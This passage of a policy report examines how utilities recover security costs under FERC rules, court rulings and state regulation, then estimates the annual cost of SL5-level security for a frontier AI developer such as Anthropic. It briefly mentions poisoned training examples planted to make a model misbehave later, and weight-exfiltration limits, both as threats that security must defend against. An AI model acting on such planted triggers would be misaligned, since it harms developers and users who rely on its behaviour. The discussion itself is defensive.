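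Information sharing is an exception. A utility can keep deferring its costs for as long as it voluntarily takes part in an eligible program, and even a longstanding member can apply to defer its future costs. TAPS, which represents transmission-dependent utilities, objected to a reward with no end date. State regulators in Maryland and Pennsylvania noted that most large investor-owned utilities already belonged to CRISP, directly or through a regional grid operator. FERC relied on the statute's wording, in which Congress told it to encourage "participation" and not just new membership. The critics have the better economic argument, because paying a company to stay in a program it likes, when it can already charge customers for the costs, adds little security.

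### The return ends when a measure becomes mandatory

A utility loses the incentive as soon as a law or standard requires the measure. It can't defer any more expenses, and it must take the remaining balance out of the rate base and treat it as an ordinary expense that year. In the $3 million example, if the monitoring became mandatory after two years, the utility would have earned a return of $486,000 and would give up the other $324,000. It could still seek to recover the remaining $1.8 million from customers, but without a return.

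The current regulation, in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Investment Provisions* (2023), also lets a utility earn the incentive for complying early with a standard that FERC has approved but does not yet enforce. The incentive lasts from when the utility complies until the standard takes effect. *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a utility that would earn the incentive for six months by upgrading in January for a standard that takes effect in July.

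One of the two prequalified items, internal network monitoring, is becoming mandatory for the grid's more important computer systems. Earlier in 2023 FERC had ordered NERC to write a standard for it, and FERC (2025) has since added that standard, CIP-015-1, to the mandatory set. Once its requirements take effect, a utility can no longer earn the incentive on the monitoring they cover, although monitoring of less important systems could still qualify.

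The cutoff protects customers from paying a bonus for measures the law already requires, but it also gives utilities a reason to prefer that good practices stay voluntary. The Maryland and Pennsylvania regulators warned that companies might delay new standards to keep collecting the reward. FERC acknowledged that the teams drafting a standard might lengthen the time before it takes effect, and said it would consider whether that time was reasonable before approving the standard. The Edison Electric Institute argued instead that a company that adopts a promising measure early should not lose its reward when the measure becomes mandatory.

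### The larger reward that FERC rejected

FERC's 2022 proposal would also have added two percentage points to the ROE on eligible security investments. A utility with an ROE of 10 percent would have earned 12 percent on those investments, as long as its total ROE stayed within the range FERC considers reasonable. The bonus was larger than those FERC usually gives for transmission lines. FERC explained that security investments are small by comparison, so a smaller bonus might not affect a company's decisions.

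Even two percentage points add little on a small purchase. Shareholders would have received an extra $90,000 over five years on $3 million of equipment with the same balances as in the table.

American Electric Power, a large utility, suggested a bonus of perhaps 50 basis points on a company's entire transmission rate base. For a company with $2 billion of transmission assets, half financed by shareholders, the bonus would be $5 million a year. That would be large enough to interest a company, but the amount would depend on the company's transmission assets rather than its security spending.

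Most of the consumer advocates and state regulators who commented on the 200-point bonus opposed it. Ohio's consumer advocate called it unreasonably costly and proposed 25 to 50 points instead. Iowa's regulator feared that it would encourage companies to buy technology they did not need. TAPS disputed that security investments were small, citing the Duke and Dominion programs. Michigan's regulator thought the bonus unnecessary because the financial damage from a cyberattack already gives a utility a much stronger reason to invest.

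FERC dropped the bonus because it concluded that a return on expenses was enough to satisfy Congress without raising customers' bills too much, since expenses make up a large part of many security investments. This also avoided adding to utilities' existing incentive to favor equipment over staff and services.

Commissioner James Danly dissented, calling the order "a tepid response to a clear Congressional mandate". He objected that it excluded companies that sell at market prices and required an investment to "materially" improve security. He pointed out that Congress had used that wording about passenger rail safety elsewhere in the same act, but not about cybersecurity. He also quoted Willie Phillips, who had written in 2022 that anything less than the proposed bonus would probably be too little to make utilities act. Phillips had since become FERC's chairman and supported the final order,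 which left out the bonus.

Danly also argued for incentives tied to results, since Congress had told FERC to include "performance-based" rates. He proposed letting companies suggest rates that depended on the number and severity of their security incidents. FERC thought this premature because nobody can easily observe whether a defense has succeeded, and none of the commenters explicitly supported the idea. Danly's reading of the statute is plausible, but his proposal has a serious practical problem because a company could earn more by failing to notice a break-in or by not reporting one.

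### Why nobody applied

No utility had started an application by September 27, 2024, nearly 15 months after the order took effect, according to Morgan Lewis. FERC had based its paperwork estimates on 50 applications a year.

Morgan Lewis offers four likely reasons. Most eligible investments probably cost only a few million dollars, so the return is small. The prequalified list has only two items. The application is complex, and a dispute over it could be expensive. Companies that sell at market prices have little reason to apply.

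FERC estimated that an application would take 80 hours and cost $7,280, and that each annual report would cost $3,640. The application and five annual reports would therefore cost $25,480, which is small compared with the shareholders' $450,000.

But other parties have 21 days to comment on an application or protest it, and FERC can send a serious dispute to settlement talks and a hearing. Morgan Lewis expects that legal fees would then probably exceed the value of the incentive, though it gives no dollar figure. If the lawyers and expert witnesses cost $500,000, that would exceed everything shareholders earned on the $3 million.

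Shareholders gain less than even the $450,000, because part of it compensates them for waiting up to five years for their money. If they would have accepted a return of 8 percent instead of 10, their extra profit is only $90,000, or three cents for every dollar the utility defers. The utility would then have to defer about $850,000 for the extra profit to cover the routine paperwork, and about $16.7 million for it to cover a $500,000 dispute.

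The utility can also count only the part of a shared cost that it allocates to the FERC-regulated rate. If 15 percent of a companywide $3 million contract goes to transmission, the extra profit falls to $13,500, which is less than the paperwork would cost. A utility might be able to charge its legal fees to customers, who would then pay for both the dispute and the incentive.

The short list of prequalified measures is a weaker explanation for the lack of applications. Internal network monitoring, which is on the list, is useful to many utilities, and companies could apply case by case for other measures. At least a few would probably have applied if the incentive had been worthwhile.

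Morgan Lewis concludes that the incentive is too small to produce the investments Congress wanted. The lack of applications only partly supports this, because it shows that utilities did not think the reward was worth requesting, but they may have bought the security anyway and recovered the cost in the usual way. A company with a formula rate can get its $3 million back promptly without proving that the spending is new, voluntary and a material improvement. Before FERC adopted the order, California's agencies similarly argued that existing cost recovery already gave utilities enough reason to pay for network monitoring.

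It is not clear whether any utility has applied for the incentive since September 2024. FERC's questions and answers about it list no applicants or approved incentives, but they are instructions for applicants, not a record of cases. As of August 2026, the regulation in the eCFR still offered only the return on deferred expenses.

The early record partly supports each side of the dispute. Danly was right that the incentive would be weak, but the bonus he wanted to keep would have added only $90,000 on a $3 million equipment purchase, which is perhaps also too little to justify a contested application. Consumer advocates had worried about the cost to customers, but the incentive costs customers nothing if no utility applies for it.

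A tax credit or other reward for AI developers' security spending could run into the same problem. The cost of applying is mostly fixed, while the reward grows with the amount spent, so a small reward attracts only companies with very large security budgets. Offering more money or approving standard measures automatically would attract more applicants, but the government would also pay for more security that companies would have bought anyway. To help developers afford a mandate, the reward would also have to cover mandated spending, which FERC's incentive excludes.

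## Power companies and utilities that cannot easily recover security costs

Merchant generators, which own power plants and sell electricity at market prices, generally can't use FERC's cybersecurity incentive. Ordinary cost recovery also does little for them because they have no cost-of-service rate. They must still follow the same CIP standards as plants owned by regulated utilities. When compliance costs rise, a merchant generator recovers the increase only if the market price rises or FERC approves a special charge.

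### What the market price covers

In regions with organized electricity markets, a merchant generator usually sells two main products. The first is energy, meaning the electricity itself. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough power, then pays every accepted seller the highest price it accepted. Offers mostly reflect the cost of fuel. A security team costs the same whether or not the plant runs, so that cost normally doesn't affect the offer.

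The second product is capacity, a promise to be available when the grid operator needs the plant. An owner can ask for a capacity payment that covers the fixed costs of staying open, including security, but whether it gets that much depends on the other plants in the auction.

Suppose a region buys 30,000 megawatts of capacity, and the owner of the most expensive plant it needs offers capacity at $3 per kilowatt per month. Every seller then receives $3. Now the owner of a 500-megawatt plant has to spend another $800,000 a year on security, or about 13 cents per kilowatt per month. If a different plant still sets the price, the price stays at $3 and the owner absorbs the whole cost. If the owner's plant sets the price and no cheaper rival replaces it, every seller in the region receives the extra 13 cents, and customers pay about $48 million more a year to cover the owner's $800,000 expense.

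A rule that raises costs at every plant is more likely to raise the market price than one that affects only a few. An owner is therefore worst off when a security rule applies to its plant but not to its competitors', as happened in New England.

### FERC's refusal to mix market prices with cost recovery

In Order No. 893, FERC refused to let merchant generators keep selling at market prices while separately recovering their cybersecurity costs. A reasonable argument for this is that a merchant generator keeps the profit when electricity prices are high, so customers who guaranteed its security costs would take on some of its risk without sharing its gains.

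Commissioner Danly objected that the refusal excluded more than 2,500 sellers. The law's wording gives him some support, because Congress asked for incentives that covered wholesale electricity sales as well as transmission. But probably fewer companies than that were left with a power plant to defend, because trading firms also hold permission to sell at market prices, and one owner can hold it separately for many projects. Some of these sellers belong to the same corporate families as regulated utilities. In August 2026 FERC gave Hillsboro Solar, an affiliate of Duke Energy Florida, permission to sell at market prices, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *Ben Duwve* page.

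FERC had rejected a much broader guarantee in January 2018. Energy Secretary Rick Perry had proposed that grid operators pay "fuel-secure" power plants their costs plus a fair return, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Rejects DOE's Grid Reliability and Resilience NOPR*. FERC instead opened a general inquiry into grid resilience.

Some owners of large computing sites may soon have to follow grid standards without having a regulated rate. In October 2026 NERC asked FERC to let it register the owners and operators of "computational loads", according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* page. NERC is worried about how these sites draw power, and its proposal is unrelated to protecting AI models from theft. If registration leads to expensive duties, these companies will have to recover the cost through their computing prices.

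### New England's charge for critical power plants

Three years before Order No. 893, FERC approved an arrangement that let some merchant generators keep selling at market prices while also collecting the cost of meeting certain CIP standards through a regulated charge. FERC later refused to allow almost exactly the same thing.

ISO New England, which runs the region's grid and electricity markets, calculates how much power can flow across parts of the grid without risking a failure that spreads. It began designating the transmission lines critical to these calculations in 2013 and the critical power plants in 2014. Every facility on the bulk power system has to meet the basic CIP standards, but designated facilities also have to meet the stricter standards for medium-impact systems. The deadline for meeting the stricter standards was April 1, 2016.

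In the proceeding that led to FERC's *Order Accepting Proposed Rate Schedule* (2020), the owners reported spending about $300,000 to $2.1 million per facility when ISO New England first designated it, and then $100,000 to $800,000 a year. These sums are modest for a large power plant, but most competing plants didn't have to pay them, and ISO New England acknowledged that its tariff, which sets its rates and rules, gave the owners no way to recover them.

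Negotiations over a remedy began in 2015 and took about five years. The proposal won 63.84 percent of the vote in NEPOOL, the association of companies that take part in the region's market, short of the two thirds needed for NEPOOL's formal support. ISO New England filed it with FERC anyway in January 2020, as Schedule 17 of its tariff.

Any owner of a designated facility can use Schedule 17, including owners of merchant transmission lines. RTO Insider's *DC Circuit Shoots down NE Utilities on CIP Cost Recovery Cutoff Date* (2022) gives the example of Cross-Sound Cable, a 24-mile undersea line between New England and Long Island. The owner has to apply to FERC individually and show that its costs are reasonable. The application can cover equipment, operating expenses, and the associated administrative and regulatory costs. Including administrative and regulatory costs matters because the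 cost of applying was one reason utilities ignored the federal incentive.

Once FERC approves an owner's costs, ISO New England adds them to the bills of the region's transmission customers and sends the money to the owner. Each customer pays in proportion to the load it serves that month, or to the transmission capacity it reserves for sending power through or out of the region. Many of these customers are local utilities, which collect the money from homes and businesses. Many of the people who pay have therefore never bought power from the designated plant, though everyone who pays benefits from a stable grid.

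The New England States Committee on Electricity, which represents the region's governors, supported Schedule 17 on some conditions. It wanted to limit recovery to costs that resulted directly from the designation and that the owner could not collect in another way. FERC left those questions to be decided in individual applications. Several owners also wanted the schedule to include an automatic formula rate. FERC declined but said they could ask for one when they applied.

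FERC's acceptance of Schedule 17 and its later refusal seem to reflect a difference in the kind of spending. Schedule 17 covers extra costs that a few companies must bear because the grid operator has singled out their facilities, while the incentive in Order No. 893 rewards voluntary spending. FERC was evidently more willing to let a competitive company collect a regulated charge when the company had no choice about the cost and the whole region benefited.

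### Why the owners could not recover earlier costs

FERC approved Schedule 17 but let each owner recover only the costs it incurred after its own application took effect. By then the owners had been complying for years. They estimated that complying at a facility designated in 2015 had cost between $700,000 and $5.3 million through 2019. Two of them, Cogentrix and Vistra, took FERC to court.

FERC had relied on the filed rate doctrine, under which a utility may charge only the rates it has filed with the commission. A related rule against retroactive ratemaking bars FERC from raising current rates to make up for money a company failed to collect in the past. These rules let customers know what a service costs when they buy it.

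The owners' best argument was that section 219 of the Federal Power Act guarantees recovery of "all" prudent compliance costs, including those from earlier years. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in January 2022. Writing for the court in *Cogentrix Energy Power Management, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Randolph (2022) explained that section 219 also requires rates to be just and reasonable. Courts had long treated the filed rate doctrine as part of how FERC meets that requirement, so Congress had not set the doctrine aside.

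Cogentrix and Vistra also argued that Schedule 17 could not change a rate retroactively because no earlier rate covered these security costs. The court replied that the companies already had a rate on file for their power plants. They had provided the same service to the same customers before and after FERC approved the schedule, so the new charge changed an existing rate.

Finally, the companies argued that customers had known a later adjustment was possible. Courts allow retroactive changes when customers have adequate notice that a rate is provisional, and the companies said section 219 itself gave that notice. The court did not decide whether a statute could ever do so, but it found that neither section 219 nor FERC's regulation provided for retroactive adjustments, and it denied the petition.

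FERC had softened the result a little in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2020). According to Randolph, an owner could include the undepreciated part of its past equipment purchases. The most expensive facility in the owners' estimate had $2.1 million in initial costs and $3.2 million in running costs over four years. If the whole $2.1 million went on equipment with a ten-year life, the owner could still recover the six tenths that remained after four years, or $1.26 million, but would lose the other $4.04 million.

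The owners lost this money because they complied with the standards before they had an approved way to charge for compliance, not because anyone had found the spending imprudent. Section 219 therefore offers less protection than its text alone suggests. The limit hardly affects a company with a formula rate. A company without a suitable rate has to negotiate one first, and it can't later recover the compliance costs it incurs during those months.

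### Centralia and the cost of a federal order

On December 16, 2025, the Department of Energy used emergency powers to order the power company TransAlta to keep Unit 2 of its Centralia coal plant in Washington state available for 90 days, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2025). State law required the plant to close by the end of that year. The department issued the order before anyone had settled who would pay, and a dispute followed. Like a security mandate, the order made a company spend money for the benefit of others, though it had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

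TransAlta asked FERC to approve a fixed charge of $19.9 million for keeping the unit available during the first order, plus a variable charge if it ran. Utility Dive reported that TransAlta had failed to agree on these charges with the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits power in the Northwest, or with the other grid organizations involved. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *The tab to keep a Pacific Northwest coal plant on standby* (2026), TransAlta's chief executive, Joel Hunter, repeatedly stressed to stock analysts that the company was complying with the Department of Energy, though he did not expect the plant to restart on coal.

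In the fall of 2026, FERC decided that TransAlta was owed payment even though its Centralia unit had produced no electricity, and that only utilities in the Northwest should pay, but it rejected the company's plan for collecting the money (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*). TransAlta was still bearing the cost for the time being, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Ruling* (2026). On October 19, according to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC again rejected a TransAlta proposal to recover the costs of an emergency order, but it did so without prejudice, so the company can try again.

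Two Indiana utilities had an easier time. FERC let them recover the costs of complying with similar orders from the northern and central regions of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, Utility Dive reported. MISO already bills companies across its territory, so it could add another charge. No single organization does the same for the whole Northwest, which makes it much harder to assign costs to that region.

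The costs also grow as the government issues more orders. The Department of Energy issued 16 emergency orders in 2025 and another 35 by the middle of June 2026, according to Utility Dive. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes coal power, estimated in March that keeping six coal plants open had cost Americans more than $230 million. Cost recovery protects the companies that receive such orders, but it gives the government little reason to ask whether an order is worth the cost, since the money doesn't come from the federal budget.

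### Delays, freezes and refunds at regulated utilities

A utility with a monopoly can also lose money on a security rule if it has to wait to raise its rates. In the earlier example, a rule required $40 million of equipment and $6 million a year in other spending. If that rule took effect just after a rate case and the next one was three years away, the utility would miss out on about $39.7 million. It could then put the equipment's remaining $28 million of value into the rate base and collect about $80 million over the following seven years, two thirds of what it would have collected without the delay.

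The loss is smaller if other costs fall or sales rise in the meantime. The utility can also avoid most of it by using a rider or by getting permission, before it spends the money, to defer the cost. Long lead times can also reduce the loss. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 new CIP standards to support virtualization, which lets one physical computer do the work of several. They take effect in April 2028, according to the Troutman Energy Report, so a utility has about two years to plan a rate case around them.

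A rate freeze makes the wait longer. In July 2025 Georgia's utility commission approved a freeze through 2028 on Georgia Power's base rates, the part of the bill set in general rate cases. The company could still ask separately to recover storm repair costs. If a state or federal agency imposes an expensive new security rule during such a freeze, the utility's shareholders have to cover the cost unless the commission makes a similar exception.

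A commission can also let a utility collect a cost and later order it to refund the money. Washington's Utilities and Transportation Commission let Avista raise its rates to pay for investments in the Colstrip coal plant, subject to possible refunds. It later denied full recovery of Avista's 2024 and 2025 investments and ordered a reduction of $5.86 million, with refunds from January 2026, 92.9 ZZU reported. Coal plants attract far more opposition than security spending, so the case is probably a poor guide to how often regulators refuse security costs.

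Refunds can reach back much further when the dispute is about profit. In March 2026 FERC set the base return on equity (ROE) for New England's transmission owners at 9.57 percent and backdated it to October 2014, with interest, according to the Troutman Energy Report. An appeals court had sent the case back to FERC in 2017. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld a FERC decision ordering multi-year refunds from transmission owners in MISO (Howland, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FERC decision ordering refunds from MISO transmission owners*).

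These refunds are consistent with the Cogentrix decision because, as Randolph had noted, rates can change retroactively after a court invalidates one of FERC's decisions. In the New England power plants' case, there was no earlier decision to overturn. Refunds make a regulated utility's profit on security equipment less certain, though the utility would still recover what it paid for the equipment. If shareholders financed $20 million of it, each percentage point of ROE would be worth $200,000 in the first year, and FERC might order the utility to refund some of that a decade later.

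### Public anger over electricity bills

Regulators also have to consider whether the public will accept another rate increase. US electricity prices rose faster than general inflation in 2025. That November, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the state utility commission with Democrats who had campaigned against high bills. The same month, Mikie Sherrill was elected governor of New Jersey after promising to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates.

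The pressure continued in 2026. Rising rates, clean energy mandates and grid reliability were main topics in a television interview with the chair of Washington's utility commission that November (Taylor, 2026, *Washington utility regulator weighs rising rates, clean energy mandates and grid reliability*).

Security is a small part of the problem. The program in the example would initially add $1.13 to a monthly bill, which few people would notice on its own. But commissions usually judge a rate request as a whole, and customers who already struggle to pay care about the total bill. A commission that wants to hold bills down can't easily refuse the cost of complying with a federal standard. It can more easily reject voluntary security programs, delay recovery or cut the utility's ROE.

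Political pressure could therefore affect security measures above the legal minimum more than it affects compliance with the CIP standards. This is a plausible inference from how rate cases work. The elections in Georgia and New Jersey were about the total bill, and neither candidates nor voters seem to have paid much attention to security spending.

### Small water systems

Water systems have captive customers too, and publicly owned ones can often raise their own rates without asking a state commission. Many still can't afford a security program. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people.

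The cost of basic security doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of customers. Suppose a water system with 500 households needs $50,000 a year for monitoring, backups and part of a specialist's time. It would have to charge each household $100 a year. A system with 100,000 households could spend ten times as much and charge each $5. Both can legally collect the money, but the smaller system's council has to ask each household for 20 times as much, and perhaps postpone replacing a broken pump.

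In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to introduce cybersecurity checks for these water systems without a new law or a formal rulemaking. States already inspect water systems regularly through sanitary surveys. The EPA told states in a memorandum that these surveys must also cover the cybersecurity of the equipment that controls treatment and distribution. If inspectors found a significant deficiency, the state would have to make sure the water system fixed it.

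Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court, joined by two trade associations, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its authority and had created a new legal duty without the legally required public notice and comment. They also objected to the burden on small and rural systems. The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 while it considered the case, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

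The court never issued a final decision, so the case doesn't establish that the mandate was unlawful or that water systems could not have paid for it. Because the EPA issued the mandate as a memorandum, its opponents had a strong procedural argument unrelated to cost. But the cost gave them a reason to make that argument, even though water systems could legally pass it on to their customers. The EPA's offer of free help with assessments did not win the opponents over.

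### What makes recovery possible

The cases differ in whether the company has a monopoly, whether the people paying can avoid the charge, and whether a regulator or local government has approved a way to collect it.

| Case | Monopoly? | Payers unable to avoid the charge? | Approved way to collect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's security program | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Almost automatic recovery through formula rates |
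| New England's critical merchant plants before Schedule 17 | No | No | No | Only what the market price happened to cover |
| The same plants after a successful application | No | Yes | Yes | Recovery of new costs |
| Centralia in October 2026 | No | Yes, in principle | No | A right to payment but no money yet |
| Utility under a rate freeze | Yes | Yes | No | Shareholders pay unless there is an exception |
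| Small water system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal recovery, but a high cost per household |

New England's merchant plants had no monopoly before or after Schedule 17. Schedule 17 specified who would pay their security costs and gave ISO New England the authority to bill them. The people paying also had to be captive, because if a large buyer could have avoided the charge by switching to another transmission network, the cost would have fallen on everyone who stayed. A monopoly is a convenient source of captive customers, but the people who pay don't have to be customers of the company that spends the money.

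The first premise of the funding argument is therefore too broad. Utilities with formula rates reliably recover mandated security costs, and other utilities usually recover much of the cost after a delay. Merchant generators recover these costs only when the market or a special tariff allows it. A frontier developer without a monopoly could in principle have a charge like Schedule 17, but the government would have to find payers who can't avoid the charge and put it in place before the developer starts spending. The government would also need enough payers to keep each share small, and the number needed depends first on how much the security costs.

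## What it costs to secure a frontier AI developer

No one has published a credible estimate of what it would cost one AI developer to reach SL5. Nevo comes closest, writing in a proposal for a national security sprint that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions in funding", but does not explain where the number comes from. A rough calculation from that figure puts the extra cost for a leading developer at about $1 billion to $16 billion a year. Anthropic could pay the lower amount easily and the higher amount for several years. Neither amount would let it reach SL5 quickly, because secure buildings and chips take years to design and build.

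### What the money would buy

Some of the technology for SL5 doesn't exist yet. The draft SL5 standard tells developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, such as training examples planted to make a model misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker. Nevo wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop tools that repair insecure software and prove mathematically that programs do what they should. Leading labs may depend on billions of lines of code, far too many to check by hand. Funding this research doesn't guarantee a result by a certain date. Most of the results would be useful to every developer, so having each company pay for the same work would be wasteful.

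Buildings and hardware are probably the largest cash expense. The draft standard borrows from the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The secure area needs an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out. It can't have windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Computers that hold the most sensitive weights sit in shielded cabinets inside this area.

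SL5 also requires chips that encrypt everything they send to each other, resist physical tampering, and keep their memory private even if an attacker controls the computer they are attached to. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on that computer's main processor for some of this protection, so Thiergart and colleagues consider them inadequate. A chipmaker has to add such features before it finalizes a design, so a developer that wants them must persuade its supplier years before it buys the chips.

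Staff costs are easier to estimate. Under the draft standard, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave, so a two-person post takes about ten. At $400,000 a year each in pay and other costs, one post would cost about $4 million a year, and 50 would cost about $200 million. The company would also have to investigate employees before giving them access and screen them again every 13 to 18 months.

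Ongoing operations include watching for disloyal employees, inspecting hardware for tampering, reviewing suspicious data by hand and testing defenses with practice attacks. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA carry out such attacks on important AI systems four times a year, using secret software flaws and physical break-ins as well as ordinary hacking.

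Encryption and monitoring also take up computing capacity that would otherwise train models or serve customers. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not work as fast as AI data centers move data, and that stopping an attack can mean giving up valuable computing time. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's financial profile *Anthropic*. That is about $107 million a day. If the company shut down a tenth of its computers for one day to investigate a suspected break-in, it would waste nearly $11 million.

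A developer can offset most of this overhead by buying more chips, if they are available, but slower research is much harder to offset.

### How strict security slows research

Under the draft standard, the most important weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because models are so large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter and an outgoing limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need 32 days to copy a model of that size, even if every other defense failed.

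The same limit restricts how much output researchers can get from the model, though perhaps not by much. One megabyte per second is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens, the word fragments models write in. Sacra describes an Anthropic biology project in which about 950 AI agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 2,800 per second. The company could run about 90 such projects at once before reaching the limit.

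Other rules would probably slow researchers more. They couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because the developer must test and approve every program first. Each enclave has to fit in one building and can't connect directly to another, so large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives carried by hand. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. They reduce the burden somewhat by letting researchers run experiments more freely outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the secure network.

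Personnel rules also cause delays. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry. She also expected that restricting access to information as strictly as most government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote desert data center.

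A delay can cost more than the security equipment. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If stricter security had set its growth back by three months, the company would have lost about that much revenue in the third quarter alone. Its profit would have fallen by less, because it would also have needed less computing power. The loss would be smaller under a mandate that slowed every developer equally. A subsidy could replace some of the lost revenue but couldn't restore a company's lead over its competitors.

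Because SL5 rules out outside connections, a developer might not be able to sell a model protected at that level. The draft standard describes only internal use, and Thiergart said in her talk that it was an open question whether companies could keep running these models for users. If they couldn't, a mandate covering models already on sale would cost developers most of their revenue. The most plausible early use of SL5 is therefore to protect a powerful model that a company uses for its own research.

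### What companies need from the government

Thiergart thought that companies would need to work with the government to reach SL5, but not SL4 or below. The clearest reason is vetting, because a private company can check references, interview acquaintances and search records it can legally access, but it lacks the government's access to intelligence about foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information or a new law. Nevo adds that employment law might have to change, and cites nuclear power as a precedent.

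The government could also provide better equipment. NSA-certified encryption devices meet a higher standard than those available to ordinary companies. The Trusted Foundry program could supply some secure components, but only to companies that work for the government. Thiergart and colleagues treat both as useful additions rather than requirements. Nevo wants the government to share some of its technology for protecting chips from tampering, which it has sometimes kept secret.

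Nevo considers a highly secure AI data center unlikely without government support. This seems to be partly a judgment about incentives, since the proposal also argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. But a company couldn't buy equivalent practice attacks at any price, because commercial testers can't reproduce an intelligence agency's best methods.

### A range for the annual cost

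The security cost to one developer could be much lower than Nevo's "tens of billions." That figure may include chips and buildings the company would have bought anyway, and several developers might share the facilities, which Nevo wants the government to own.

The low estimate below assumes that the facilities cost $20 billion and that security accounts for a tenth of this. The high estimate assumes that they cost $50 billion, that all of this is extra spending for security, and that one developer pays all of it. Both spread the cost evenly over five years and ignore interest. The remaining assumptions are also guesses, chosen to show how large each part could plausibly be.

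| Annual cost | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | $0.4bn | $10.0bn | $2bn or $50bn over five years |
| Staff, vetting and operations | $0.2bn | $1.5bn | 500 people at $400,000, or 3,000 at $500,000 |
| Research | $0.1bn | $1.0bn | One company's own program |
| Computing overhead | $0.4bn | $3.9bn | 1% or 10% of Anthropic's computing expense |
| Total | $1.1bn | $16.4bn | |

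The table leaves out slower research and lost sales. Buildings and hardware account for most of the high estimate, so it depends heavily on Nevo's figure of "tens of billions." If that meant $90 billion, the high estimate would rise to $24.4 billion a year.

Anthropic's computing contracts offer another way to estimate the cost of buildings and hardware. According to Sacra, the company expects to spend about $447.5 billion under them before 2031. If a tenth of that capacity needed SL5 protection and cost 10 percent more as a result, Anthropic would pay an extra $4.5 billion, or roughly $1 billion a year. That is much closer to the low estimate than the high one, so the high estimate is better understood as a test of what a developer could survive than as a prediction.

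### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's net losses make its finances look worse than they are. The company lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of this was an accounting charge (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Its net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 came mostly from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss that quarter was only $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without stock-based pay and charitable charges, it had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent.

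The amended prospectus gives third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, slightly more than the preliminary $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, and four quarters of the same computing expense would cost $39.5 billion. The estimates then compare with Anthropic's means as follows:

- **Low:** $1.1 billion ÷ $67.8 billion = 1.6 percent of revenue, and $1.1 billion ÷ $39.5 billion = 2.8 percent of computing expense.
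- **High:** $16.4 billion ÷ $67.8 billion = 24 percent of revenue, and $16.4 billion ÷ $39.5 billion = 42 percent of computing expense.

Anthropic could clearly afford the low estimate. The high estimate exceeds the roughly $10 billion the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter adjusted margin, so it would have to draw on savings, raise more money or cut other spending.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. It then went public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors bought 980 million at $83, or about $81 billion worth, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Existing shareholders had planned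 to sell about 24 million of the shares. If they sold that many, the company received about $79 billion before fees, enough to pay the high estimate for almost five years.

However, Anthropic needs much of this money for other things. Its computing and infrastructure commitments total about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales stopped growing, an extra $16 billion a year would be a serious problem.

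Anthropic's spending on computing also shows how much it will pay for speed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that in the third quarter the company used $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at a significantly higher price than it pays under long contracts. At the low estimate of $1.1 billion a year, security would take more than four years to cost that much. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because extra computing power can bring in revenue almost immediately and better security usually can't. But Anthropic can't plausibly say that it lacks the money for the low estimate when it can spend this much on short-term computing in one quarter.

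Neither Nolan nor Sacra reports Anthropic's current security budget, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the low estimate the company already spends.

### The same bill for a smaller company

A smaller developer needs less computing power, but it doesn't need proportionally fewer guards, shielded rooms or security engineers. Anthropic was much smaller a year earlier, so its 2025 figures can stand in for those of a smaller competitor. Its revenue that year was $4.585 billion. Its computing expense was $4.381 billion for the first nine months, or about $5.8 billion at an annual rate.

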